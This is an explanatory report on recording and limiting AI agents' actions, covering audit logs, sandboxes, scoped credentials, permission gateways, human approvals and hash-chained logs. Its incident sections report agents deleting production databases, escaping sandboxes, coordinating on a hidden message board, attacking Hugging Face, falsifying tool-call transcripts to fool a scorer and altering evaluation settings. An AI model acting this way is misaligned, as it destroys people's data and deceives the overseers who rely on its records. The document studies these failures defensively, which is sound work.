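Doubling the number of calls to 30 more than triples the total, to about 4,800 KB. OpenTelemetry's optional chat history field would cause this growth if a developer recorded the full history with every request. Storing each message once and referring to it from later entries avoids the repetition.

Even with each message stored only once, the log for a task would be about 25 times the size of the records in IBM's example of a mainframe job. But storage is now so cheap that this matters much less. At 620 MB a day, the logs for 250 working days take up 155 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop's disk. The cost may matter more to a company with thousands of busy agents, or one that pays a monitoring service by volume.

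AWS suggests reducing the cost by keeping different logs for different periods: 7 to 14 days for debugging, 30 to 90 days for investigating incidents, and one to seven years for legal compliance. The repeated message lists would take up 56 GB over two weeks (ten working days). Nobody would need to keep them longer if another log held each message once.

### Passwords and personal data in the log

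For an office of this size, privacy is a stronger reason than cost to leave content out. A full log brings together data that a company's access rules keep separate. If an agent reads forty customer records to find the right one, the log contains copies of all forty. A programmer without permission to open the customer database may be able to read them in the log while fixing a fault in the agent.

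Logs that record failed logins can also collect passwords, as Anderson warned in 1980. A mistyped password may differ from the real one by a single character, and people sometimes type their password where their name should go. Anyone who could read the log could then log in as that user.

With agents, a password can get into the log without a typing mistake. An agent investigating why a program cannot connect to a database may open the program's settings file, which contains the database password. The harness adds the file to the message list, and a log of tool results makes another copy. NIST reports that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in settings files and logs. Many work for anyone who presents them, and some remain valid for a long time. An agent may also ask its user for a password, and the reply would go into the transcript.

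AWS advises companies to remove personal data before it reaches the log, because anyone with access to the log may see it. An automatic filter can do this, but it will miss some secrets and may remove useful evidence. If it treated customer numbers as personal data and replaced both 2217 and 2271 with "removed", no reviewer could find the agent's mistake. If it instead replaced each number with its own code and used that code every time, reviewers could still tell the two customers apart.

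Sharif's draft keeps raw personal data out of the log in another way. It records a hash of the tool's parameters, which is a short fingerprint calculated from them. Someone who has kept the original parameters can recalculate the hash and check that it matches, but someone with only the log cannot read the parameters. The draft also hashes the description of any task one agent gives another, so an investigator would have to find that description elsewhere.

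Hashing also protects short, predictable data poorly. If the wholesaler has 10,000 customers and 1,000 plausible credit limits, there are only 10 million combinations. An ordinary computer could hash them all in less than a minute and find the one that matched the log. Adding a secret value before hashing would prevent this, provided the secret stayed out of the log.

For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing sensitive or bulky content separately and putting only a reference to it in the record. This seems best for the wholesaler, because programmers could use the short entries to find faults while only investigators could open the full messages. The entries should still include the customer number and the old and new limits, because otherwise investigating even a simple mistake would require access to the restricted store. The company should also log every time someone opens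 the store, since it would hold more personal data than most employees could otherwise reach.

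## How can an AI agent's access be limited as well as recorded?

Four methods can limit what an agent does: a sandbox that gives it access only to listed files and network addresses, credentials that expire quickly and work for only one task, a gateway that checks each call against a policy, and a person's approval before any irreversible action. Each misses some harmful calls that another would stop. In July 2025 and April 2026, agents with almost none of these limits deleted companies' live databases.

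In a September 1974 paper that Williams and Schrager reprint, Schrager set three conditions for relying on identification and journaling alone. Managers needed enough power over users to punish misuse severely, staff had to be able to find and correct a wrong change quickly, and the centre had to be able to keep working until they did. An agent fails the first condition because the wholesaler cannot dismiss or prosecute it. Whether it meets the other two depends on the action. Staff can restore customer 2271's credit limit from the log in a minute, but they cannot call back an email.

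### Listing files and addresses

An administrator sets up a sandbox by listing the folders that the agent's programs may read or change and the network addresses they may contact. The operating system refuses access to anything unlisted, as ACF2 did, and checks each file as a program opens it, as ADEPT-50 did.

A sandbox would have stopped the grep command that searched the customer folder from following a link into payroll. If the sandbox contains only the customer folder, the link's target does not exist inside it, and the command opens none of the 300 payroll files. The administrator does not need to know that the link exists.

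However, the sandbox has to allow a connection to the customer database, and it cannot distinguish a correct request on that connection from a wrong one. Similarly, Surapani and colleagues write that a sandbox may stop a command that erases the disk but cannot determine whether the user's task justifies sending a particular email.

The check also has to run where the agent cannot interfere with it. Pirch and colleagues tested four agents, and none ran its file checks at a higher privilege level than the part that processes incoming text. Even Nvidia's NemoClaw, which wraps an existing agent in a restricted environment, did not. An attacker who took over an agent with a malicious message might therefore also bypass its file checks.

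### Credentials for one task

An agent with a permanent password has the same powers whatever it is working on. Surapani and colleagues describe an alternative in which it receives authority only when it needs it:

1. The harness proves its identity with a credential that opens nothing else.
2. When the agent proposes a call, the harness sends the call to an issuing service, along with the user's identity and the task.
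3. The service checks the company's policy and issues a credential for that resource, which might last ten minutes.
4. The database accepts the credential until it expires.

The credential should cover only actions that are allowed for both Ortiz and the agent, much as ADEPT-50 gave a job only the clearance that its user and terminal shared. For Ortiz's task, it might allow the agent to read customer records and change credit limits. The database would then reject a command to delete the customer table.

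The database would probably still accept the change to customer 2271, because most credentials are too coarse to specify a customer. A common permission called "email.send", for example, lets its holder send email to any recipient. A type of token called a macaroon can carry extra restrictions, so the harness could add "customer 2217 only" to the token before using it. This works only if the database can interpret and enforce the restriction.

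It is also hard to choose when a credential should expire, because it may run out during a long task or remain valid after a short one has finished.

### A gateway that checks the arguments

A gateway can catch the change to customer 2271 if it compares the customer number in the call with the one in Ortiz's instruction. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, built a gateway that makes comparisons of this kind:

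1. Before the agent starts, a separate model turns the user's request into a list of permissions. It sees only the request and trusted descriptions of the tools. Each permission specifies a tool, its effect, where each argument must come from, the stage of the task, and how many times the agent may use it.
2. Ordinary software checks every call against the list. It runs calls that match and refuses calls that break a rule.
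3. If the list has no relevant permission, another isolated model judges whether the request requires one, and may add it.
4. Results from tools go back to the agent as data and can never create a permission.

For Ortiz's task, the list would allow one use of set_credit_limit, with the customer number and the amount taken from Ortiz's message. A call with 2271 would fail. If Ortiz had given a company name instead, the customer number would have to come from looking up that name.

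Checking a tool call's arguments matters because an attacker may change only the arguments. In Li and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient of a bill, and a hidden instruction changes the account number but leaves the tool and the amount as the user wanted.

The gateway corresponds to SHARE's designated interface program, and like that program it must be the only route to the data. The database password should therefore be stored in the gateway and not given to the agent, because an agent with the password could connect to the database directly from its shell.

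### Approval by a person

SHARE wanted its central service to either allow or refuse a request. An approval step adds the option of holding the request until a person decides. Surapani and colleagues would reserve this step for high-risk actions such as payments, deletions, outside messages and changes to permissions.

They argue that a prompt with only the words "Allow this action?" is of little use. The request should show the exact action and its arguments, the data involved and the sources that influenced the agent. The user should be able to approve the action once, narrow it, edit it or refuse it.

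The table compares the four methods on calls that might occur during Ortiz's task, including two that could come from an instruction hidden in a customer record. It assumes that:

- the sandbox lists the customer folder, the database and the mail server
- the credential covers reading customer records and changing credit limits
- the gateway allows one change, to the customer Ortiz named, and no email, but does not trace what shell commands open
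- the company requires approval for deletions and outside email

| Call | Sandbox | Credential | Gateway | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change customer 2271's limit | Allows | Allows | Stops | Not required |
| Search that reaches payroll through a link | Stops | Allows | Allows | Not required |
| Email the customer list to an outsider | Allows | Stops | Stops | Ortiz decides |
| Delete the customer table | Allows | Stops | Stops | Ortiz decides |

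If Ortiz had also asked the agent to email the customer a confirmation, the credential would have to allow email. The credential would then no longer stop the agent from emailing out the customer list, but the gateway could still block that email by checking the recipient.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes software from a user's descriptions. On the ninth day the agent deleted the app's production database, which held the live data. SaaStr, Lemkin's organisation for people in the software business, reports that the database contained 1,206 records of executives and over 1,196 company profiles. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the app was a demonstration that used real data.

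Replit used one database for both testing and live data, so an agent that could experiment with the app could also destroy its live data. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to change anything. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and SaaStr writes that Replit had no way to enforce one. The agent also generated a false statement that nobody could restore the data. Lemkin recovered it himself, as Fortune (2025) reported.

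Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing separate databases for development and production, better tools for restoring earlier versions, and a planning mode in which the agent cannot change anything. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent can no longer modify the production database and reads live data from a read-only copy. An owner who removes a production database can ask for it back within seven days.

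The separation between the development and production databases has a deliberate exception. When a user publishes a new version of an app, Replit applies changes in the structure of the development database to the production one. If the agent has deleted a column during development, publishing would also delete the live column and its data. Replit flags such changes and waits for the user's approval, so protecting the live data then depends on how carefully the user reads the warning.

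PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database even though it had the separation between testing and production that Replit had lacked. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page reports that the deletion happened on April 24, 2026, while a coding agent from Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a separate copy for testing. The agent found a token in a file unrelated to its task and used it to send a delete command to Railway, the company that hosted the database.

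Jer Crane, who founded PocketOS, had created the token to add and remove web domains. In a post quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, he wrote that Railway had never warned him that the token could also delete data. Speaking for Railway, Abdelwahab largely confirms this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway offered tokens with narrower access, but did not make the difference obvious when users created one.

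Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that the same command deleted the backups and that the outage lasted 30 hours. Abdelwahab writes that the command only made the backups look unavailable and that Railway has since recovered all the data.

Customers who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion. The agent sent its command to Railway's programming interface, which deleted the data at once. SHARE's designated interface programs were meant to remove this weakness, where two routes lead to the same data but only one has the safeguard. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both routes.

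A sandbox that excluded the token file or did not allow connections to Railway would have prevented the deletion, as would a token with narrower permissions. A gateway that checked only the agent's official tools would not have prevented it if the agent could still contact Railway from its shell. Railway also recommends a newer connection for agents, with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab claims that an agent using it cannot "go rogue", but the connection does not disable a powerful old token that a developer has left in a file.

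### Where the mainframe comparison fails

Programmers listed a mainframe job's files on its cards before it ran, but nobody can list in advance all the files an agent will need. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reply to an email and attach a file from a cloud drive. The agent may have to search the drive and open several files before it finds the right one, and the initial list of permissions may not include permission to search.

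They measured the effect of such omissions by preventing ToolFence from adding permissions during a task. In simulated attacks on an agent running Llama 3.3 70B, the agent then completed 35.8% of its tasks, compared with 44.3% under the full system and 40.1% with no protection. The share of attacks that succeeded hardly changed, from 5.1% under the full system to 4.8%, so the fixed list of permissions had mostly blocked legitimate work.

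The mainframe's update program never treated a customer's notes as instructions, so it had no equivalent of prompt injection. A gateway that ignored every outside instruction would also ignore necessary ones. For example, a website may email the user a code and tell the agent to enter it on the next page. ToolFence lets the agent read such instructions and checks whether the user's request covers the resulting tool call.

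General tools cause a further problem. On ADEPT-50, permission to open a file applied to one file. Permission to use a shell covers every program the shell can start and every file those programs can open. Even with narrower tools, a permission that specifies only the tool gives little protection. Li and colleagues tested four increasingly strict kinds of permission on simulated banking tasks:

| What the permission specifies | Unauthorised calls it let through |
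|---|---|
| Tool only | 89% |
| Also the source of each argument | 85% |
| Also the stage of the task | 45% |
| Also the number of uses | 6% |

None of the four refused a legitimate call. But the researchers had added two kinds of call to the test, those made at the wrong stage and those repeated too often, so the last two checks were certain to look useful. The figures show that these checks work, but they don't show how often real attackers would try such calls.

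Surapani and colleagues recommend checking access at several layers because no single place in the system is ideal. A check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass, while a check at the database is hard to bypass but may receive only an account name.

### Permitted actions that add up to a forbidden one

Schrager warned in 1974 that people might combine services they were allowed to use "in an unforeseen manner" and do something nobody had authorised. He wanted programs to keep detailed journals so that staff could reconstruct the sequence of steps afterwards, but he did not propose a way to prevent such combinations.

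Recent systems try to stop a risky sequence of actions before it is complete. In an example from *ToolGuardian* (2026), an agent is allowed to query a database and to update a project on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The system refuses the update if the agent has already queried the database, because the update could carry its records out of the company.

To apply such a rule, the gateway must track what the agent has read. ADEPT-50's high-water mark did this when it classified new files, and often classified them too high. A gateway that blocked all outgoing messages once an agent had read anything confidential would also be too restrictive, because it would block messages that contained nothing confidential.

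Other combinations of calls exceed a limit on the total. Suppose Ortiz may raise a customer's credit limit by up to 10,000 without asking a manager. An agent acting for Ortiz that raises it by 8,000 three times has added 24,000, although each call is within the rule. The gateway needs a running total of Ortiz's increases for each customer, because a total for each task would reset whenever Ortiz started a new task.

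*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of limit with a calendar task. Each disclosure was permitted on its own, but the user had consented to only a limited total. An agent running the model Qwen3-30B exceeded that total in 22 of 60 runs, and still did so in 20 when a guard checked whether each action suited the task's purpose. A guard that added up the disclosures reduced this to zero and did not interfere with any of 120 harmless runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so the size of the problem depends on the model.

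Pandey and colleagues also proved that some violations escape any guard that examines one run at a time, unless it sometimes raises false alarms. Their example is an assistant that may tell outsiders when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Suppose that the same times are free in two runs. In one, the user is busy with an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers 10 o'clock. In the other, the user is busy with a confidential job interview, and it offers 11. Both offers are acceptable alone, but the difference between them depends on the secret. The rule that the assistant has broken is:

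if request₁ = request₂ and free times₁ = free times₂, then offer₁ = offer₂

A single run always satisfies this rule, because it can only be compared with itself. A guard that checks only one run and never raises a false alarm must therefore let every run through.

The researchers then asked nine AI models to judge the runs one action at a time, with 30 trials for each model. Eight models never blocked an action. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked an action in three trials, but it also blocked one in a trial of a harmless version. When the models saw both runs together, eight detected the problem every time and Llama-4-Maverick detected it in 17 trials.

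These were constructed cases. In 80 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the assistant, the researchers found no such leak. The simplest way to prevent one is to give the assistant only the user's free times, so that the reasons the user is busy cannot influence which times it offers. The assistant would then be less useful when those reasons matter, for example when the user is willing to move a lunch but not an interview.

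### What the limits cost

Stricter limits can make an agent fail at legitimate work. Li and colleagues compared several defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the material the agent reads. CaMeL, one of the systems they tested, has one model plan the task from the user's request while an isolated model reads untrusted material. These are the results for an agent running Qwen3-max:

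| Defence | Tasks completed when there was no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 21.2% |
| Filter on which tools the agent may use | 48.3% | 1.5% |
| CaMeL | 43.1% | 0% |
| ToolFence | 64.3% | 0% |

On the tasks Li and colleagues timed, ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as the unprotected agent and CaMeL took 12.95 times as long. They designed ToolFence, so other researchers might find a smaller gap. ToolFence did much worse on AgentLAB, a benchmark whose attacks are spread over many records in a long task. There it cut the attack success rate from 76.3% to 29.4%, which is still far too high for an agent that can make payments.

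Approvals take people's time and attention. If every tool call required one, the office with 200 employees and 60,000 calls a day would need 300 approvals a day from each employee, which would take 50 minutes at ten seconds each. Users already accept the vast majority of permission requests, according to Li and colleagues. Surapani and colleagues say that frequent requests lead people to choose "remember my approval", which lets one approval cover many actions.

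If only one task in 20 included an irreversible action, each employee would get about one request a day, and the company could reasonably expect them to read it. Some actions need no approval if the company can make them reversible. Railway's 48-hour delay takes none of the user's attention unless something has gone wrong. A delay works well for deletions, but holding every email or payment for two days would make the agent useless for much of its work.

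## What is different when an AI agent could alter its own log?

An AI agent that can alter its own log resembles Anderson's clandestine user, who controlled the machine that kept the records. But an agent acts faster than a person and may run in thousands of copies, and nobody can dismiss or prosecute it. In May 2026, researchers showed that an attacker could change the logs of three of four popular agents. In July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, while OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing them. Some of these agents falsified the records of their own tool calls, mainly to fool an automated scorer.

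### Agents and mainframe users compared

| Point of comparison | Mainframe user, about 1970 | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the log | The operating system, out of reach of users' programs | Often software that the agent's own tools can reach |
| Administrator rights | None, except for a few systems programmers | Whatever its account allows, sometimes full control |
| Speed | Hours or days for the results of a job | Seconds between one action and the next |
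| Number | Two or three hundred different people | Up to tens of thousands of copies of one model |
| Deterrents | Dismissal and prosecution | Neither |
| Text that a reviewer reads | A few words on a job card | Long explanations that the agent generates itself |

Systems programmers could sometimes reach the log, as Scherr did at MIT, but a computer centre's staff knew who they were. An agent may gain rights that nobody gave it. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July incident, its agents started in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet, but by July 9 one had full control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox.

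The Berkeley intruder of 1986 got into more than 30 computers in ten months. OpenAI's agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers between July 11 and 13. The figures are not quite comparable, because the Hugging Face servers all belonged to one company and did the same job, but the difference in speed is still very large.

When an agent has many copies, they can all use a method that one of them discovers. Scherr told two colleagues how to get free machine time. At OpenAI, an agent posted a way to falsify tool calls on the afternoon of July 9, and at least 30 agents had falsified tool calls by the end of the day. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an examination of the incident for METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI.

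Safeguards that divide control among several people assume that most of them would refuse to conspire. In 1967 Glaser wanted a log that one or two people could not destroy unnoticed. When the attack on Hugging Face began, 533 agents had already been using an improvised message board for at least four hours. Over 90% of them joined the attack.

Knowing that others read a log may deter people, but OpenAI's agents tried to alter their transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. The threat of shutdown would not have deterred them much either, since some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs so that the others could learn how the scorer worked. Ethical objections had a little more effect. One agent refused to take part in the attack because it was malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data. But Wijk and colleagues found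 that such objections rarely changed what the agents did.

### Four ways a record can fail

Suppose again that Ortiz asks the agent to change customer 2217's credit limit, and it changes customer 2271's instead. The records could then mislead a reviewer in four ways.

| Failure | Example | What contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Altering an entry | The agent edits its log so that the call refers to 2217 | The database's log, which has 2271 |
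| Preventing an entry | The agent's log has no entry for the call | The database's log, which has a change with no matching call |
| Writing a true but misleading entry | The log correctly has 2271, with the agent's description "routine correction" | Ortiz's instruction, which has 2217 |
| Giving a false account in conversation | The log is intact, but the agent tells Ortiz that it changed 2217 | The agent's own log |

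An agent needs some control over the recording software, or a way around it, to alter or prevent an entry. But it can write a misleading description or a false message without any special access. Moving the log to a place where the agent can't change it protects the entries already there, but does not make the agent's descriptions more reliable.

A false message does less harm if somebody checks it, as Lemkin did when Replit's agent told him that his data could not be recovered.

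These checks need more than one record. Surapani and colleagues point out that the model that chooses an action, the person who asked for it, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate parties. An agent with full control of its own machine could rewrite the harness's log, but it would also need administrator rights on the database to rewrite the database's log.

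### Logs in plain files

Pirch and colleagues tested whether an attacker could alter the logs of OpenClaw and three similar agents. They tried each attack up to three times and counted it as successful if any attempt worked. They judged the results with an operating-system monitor that recorded what the agents did to files and network connections.

An attacker who could only exchange messages with the agents tampered with the log files of OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw, even though IronClaw's developers made security a main goal and NemoClaw runs in a restricted environment. The attack failed on Nanobot, the simplest of the four, but the researchers had switched on its sandbox. The sandbox is off by default, so an ordinary installation might do worse.

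Most of these agents keep their logs in plain files, which lack the protection that an operating system gives its own logs. Linux, for example, can restrict a file so that programs can only append to it. Malicious skills, the add-ons that such agents install, can also overwrite an unprotected file. Online marketplaces offered over a million skills by May 2026, and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal had documented hundreds of malicious ones by February.

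OpenClaw and NemoClaw also have a security audit function, and a malicious skill evaded it on both. OpenClaw's audit recognised a dangerous instruction written in one form but missed it in others.

Changing the model made little difference. Pirch and colleagues repeated the attacks on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, and both models carried out most of them without objection. The study covered agents that people run on their own machines, not hosted coding assistants, which their suppliers control more tightly. It also tested what an attacker can make an agent do, so it is not evidence that agents would alter their logs without an attacker.

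### Falsified tool calls at OpenAI

The July incident is better evidence on that point. OpenAI was measuring how well two models could attack software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to exploit a known flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of secret text. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the others ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

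Many of the tasks were probably impossible, although their writers had not intended this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

OpenAI had also meant to isolate the agents from one another. About 1,200 of them found they could leave messages on a server that supplied software packages, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, they worked out how to calculate the secret text without attacking the program.

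Some agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym. They concluded that a scorer would check each agent's transcript, which held its reasoning text, tool calls and results, and would fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test did not check for this, so the agents could have passed by submitting the text they had calculated. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to make their work look legitimate. About 700 attacked Hugging Face, mainly for clues about how the scorer worked.

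The agents succeeded in falsifying new entries by taking over part of the software that ran their tool calls, so that the transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. One transcript contains a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the result came back immediately and read "SPOOFTEST". The command that actually ran does not appear as a tool call, so the log has a false entry in place of the true one.

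Wijk and colleagues found clear cases in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or just over 7%. All were obvious small tests like this one. OpenAI had selected transcripts connected with the message board or the attack, so the figure is not a rate for all the agents in the test or for agents in general. At least a fifth of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around half, but they used looser criteria that included some other ways of tampering with the scorer.

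This method was limited because an agent had to prepare the falsification with commands that appeared in the transcript, and it could not read any result missing from the transcript.

The investigators found no agent that had altered earlier entries in the real transcripts. Agents often edited or deleted log files inside their own containers, but OpenAI recorded the transcripts separately, so these changes did not affect the transcripts. The agents usually recognised this, and one described the local log as "Not source of truth". Some deleted entries anyway in case it helped.

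The separate storage therefore seems to have protected the entries OpenAI had already recorded, but it could not protect later ones, because the agents had found a way to control what the recorder received. Brown's write-once tape had the same weakness in 1987.

Agents also disguised their actions in other companies' records. One used stolen credentials to propose malicious code for a private Hugging Face project and described it as "Temporary CI network diagnostics; do not merge". A log could record that proposal accurately and still mislead anyone who relied on the description.

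### How reliable was the investigation?

Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but OpenAI supplied the data and could remove non-public details from their report. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the three investigators could read only a small part themselves and gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol.

These AI reviewers found the 96 transcripts with falsified tool calls, but they missed others, including one from the agent that started the message board. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out subtler falsification, but they argued that if agents had progressed from obvious tests to invisible changes, some cases in between should have turned up. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on a search that had already missed some cases.

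The reviewers also often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One did not make clear that the disguised proposal to Hugging Face was malicious. A second then suggested the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the proposal.

Protecting the log would not have prevented that mistake, because the reviewer had the transcript and misjudged it. A mainframe log contained little more than names, times and counts. A transcript also contains the agent's justification for its actions, which an AI reviewer reads along with the facts. The transcript could even include instructions aimed at the reviewer, as in other prompt injections.

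GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. The investigators did not notice it lying to them, but were not confident they would have detected a lie.

The researchers could check the transcripts against a second record, the agents' message board. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some of the rest was missing because container restarts had erased the latest part of a transcript.

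The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, which IBM's mainframe records had included. The investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

The message board was also not entirely reliable, because any agent could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents began publishing keys for digital signatures, and they had signed 429 messages by July 13. One agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

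By July 19, agents had administrator rights over the server that held the message board, and OpenAI did not copy the board's contents until the next day. The investigators were therefore relying partly on a record that the agents could probably have edited. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that the agents had changed the messages, because the agents had little reason to and their known attempts had failed.

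### The break-in at OpenAI on July 19

After the attack on Hugging Face, agents turned to OpenAI's own research systems. In one test run on July 19, they used a publicly known flaw in Linux to take full control of a machine and move on to other machines. In a separate run, agents based on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the package server. They used the keys and code to create new administrator credentials and eventually gained control of a group of research machines.

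Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) quotes another account from OpenAI, in which five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Changing a test's settings can make its results misleading even if nobody touches the log. If a change made the test easier, the log could correctly record that an agent had passed, but the pass would mean less than a reader assumed.

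These agents had much the same powers as Anderson's clandestine user, but they still had to interact with other systems. OpenAI discovered them because a security monitor flagged unusual calls involving identities and credentials. Its staff then removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created.

Wijk and colleagues examined events only up to July 13, so their finding that no agent had altered earlier entries does not cover these agents. OpenAI concluded that tampering had not affected the records its automated evaluation systems reviewed. It also reported "little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers". The journalists Satter and Seetharaman asked whether this meant there had been some attempts, and OpenAI did not respond.

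### Break-ins without concealment at Anthropic

Anthropic's models also broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, in four incidents the company disclosed between July 30 and September 9, 2026. Their instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

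In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the four incidents it examined. It concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic was assessing its own models, and four incidents are too few to show how often agents would try to hide such behaviour.

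METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate what motivated the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers.

### Deliberate concealment or careless pursuit of a task?

An agent's motives are hard to establish, so concealment counts as deliberate here if the agent's reasoning text contains a plan to hide something. The reasoning text from OpenAI's agents contains many such plans. One agent considered adding "a fake trajectory log that scorer prefers" (a trajectory is the record of an agent's run). Agents also often acknowledged that their actions were outside the task. Only three to six of them considered alerting a person, and none did.

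When agents discussed altering their transcripts, they wrote about fooling the automated scorer, not people. Wijk and colleagues found only rare, weak signs that the agents planned to evade human detection. The agents also made little effort to disguise their reasoning text, although anyone with the full transcript could read it. OpenAI attributes much of the behaviour to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend, and to persistence at tasks that seemed impossible.

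The evidence from OpenAI therefore suggests that models deliberately hid things from a program to get a better score. There is much less evidence that they planned to deceive people, and Anthropic's four cases look more like careless pursuit of a task. But a false entry written for a scorer can also mislead a person who reads the log later.

Like Scherr, the agents tampered with a record because something depended on it, in their case a score. If the wholesaler used automatic checks of its agents' logs to train or select them, the agents might have a similar reason to make failed tasks look successful.

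Log design has to allow for both careless deletion and deliberate concealment. A careless agent might delete its log to free disk space, and a reviewer who searched its reasoning text for a plan to hide something would find nothing. A second copy of the log would solve that problem. But an agent trying to hide something might look for the second copy too, and many agents could share the work of finding it.

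A gap in the log may not show whether entries were erased deliberately or lost by accident. Some of OpenAI's agents wanted to force their containers to restart to erase recent entries. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that any had succeeded, but a successful attempt might have erased its own evidence, leaving a gap like those left by accidental restarts.

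## How can a log be built so that changes to it show?

A company can keep the log on a separate system where the agent's software can add entries but not change them. It can also link the entries so that any alteration breaks a link. It then has to store a copy of the latest link somewhere else, because anyone who controls the whole log can rebuild every link. These measures protect entries only once they reach the log. To find entries that were false from the start or never arrived, the company has to compare the agent's log with the logs of the services the agent used.

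### Where to keep the log

A company can move the log away from the agent in four steps.

| Step | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Run the recorder as a separate process | The agent's code overwrites entries in the recorder's memory | Any tool under the same account can edit the log file |
| Give the recorder its own account, and let the agent's account only add entries | The agent's tools edit or delete entries | Full control of the machine overrides the permissions |
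| Put the recorder on another machine | An agent with full control of its own machine changes old entries | One administrator's password may open both machines |
| Have somebody else administer that machine | One person, or one stolen password, changes both systems | The two administrators may conspire |

Add-only permission is easy to set up in a database, which can let an account insert rows into the log table but not update or delete them. But OpenAI's agents took full control of some machines in July 2026, so a company may need the other steps too.

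Few agents come with even a separate recorder. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an AI model examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks. It found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. The best three kept append-only logs, but the frameworks' own software wrote them. A second model, from another company, also found no such record and agreed with the first on 15 of the 16 verdicts.

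A separate recorder captures only what passes through it. In one experiment, Dai and colleagues confined each agent to a network whose only exit was a logging proxy, a program that records traffic and forwards it. No connection got out by another route in any of the 84 runs.

### A chain of three entries

In a hash chain, the hash (fingerprint) of each entry also depends on the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, mᵢ)

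Here mᵢ is entry number i, H is the hash function, and h₀ is a fixed starting value.

A toy version with three-digit hashes is small enough to work out by hand. Let each entry be just a customer number, and let h₀ be 0. To get the next hash, multiply the previous one by 7, add the customer number and keep the last three digits. In Ortiz's task, the agent looks up customer 2217, changes customer 2271, and reports that it has changed 2217:

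h₁: 7 × 0 + 2217 = 2217, which gives 217

h₂: 7 × 217 + 2271 = 3790, which gives 790

h₃: 7 × 790 + 2217 = 7747, which gives 747

Suppose the agent later changes the second entry to 2217. The correct hash for that entry is now 736, so the stored 790 shows that the entry was edited. If the agent replaces 790 with 736, the third hash is wrong, because it should now be 369. If the agent replaces that too, every link is correct again, and only someone who wrote down 747 beforehand can tell that the log has changed.

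A real log uses a function such as SHA-256, which produces a hash of 256 binary digits. It is easy to find two entries with the same hash under the toy function, such as 2271 and 3271, but nobody knows how to find two with the same SHA-256 hash.

The agent can rebuild the chain even with a stronger hash function, because a computer can recalculate a million hashes in seconds. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, therefore signs the latest hash at intervals or sends it to a separate trusted service. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' permissions from a separate machine and keeps a hash chain of its decisions in a table. An administrator could still rewrite the whole table, and only a hash stored elsewhere would reveal the change.

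The *aiAuthZ* design also addresses the conflict between append-only logs and privacy. Its chain covers a hash of each entry's content rather than the content itself, so the wholesaler could erase old customer data from the log and still check that nobody had removed or reordered the entries.

### Erasing each key after use

If an agent takes over the machine that holds the log and its hashes, the entries made since the last outside copy are at risk. "Forward integrity", which Bellare and Yee described for audit logs in 1997, requires that an intruder who takes over the machine be unable to change earlier entries without detection, even after finding every key still stored there. They developed the underlying idea in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001).

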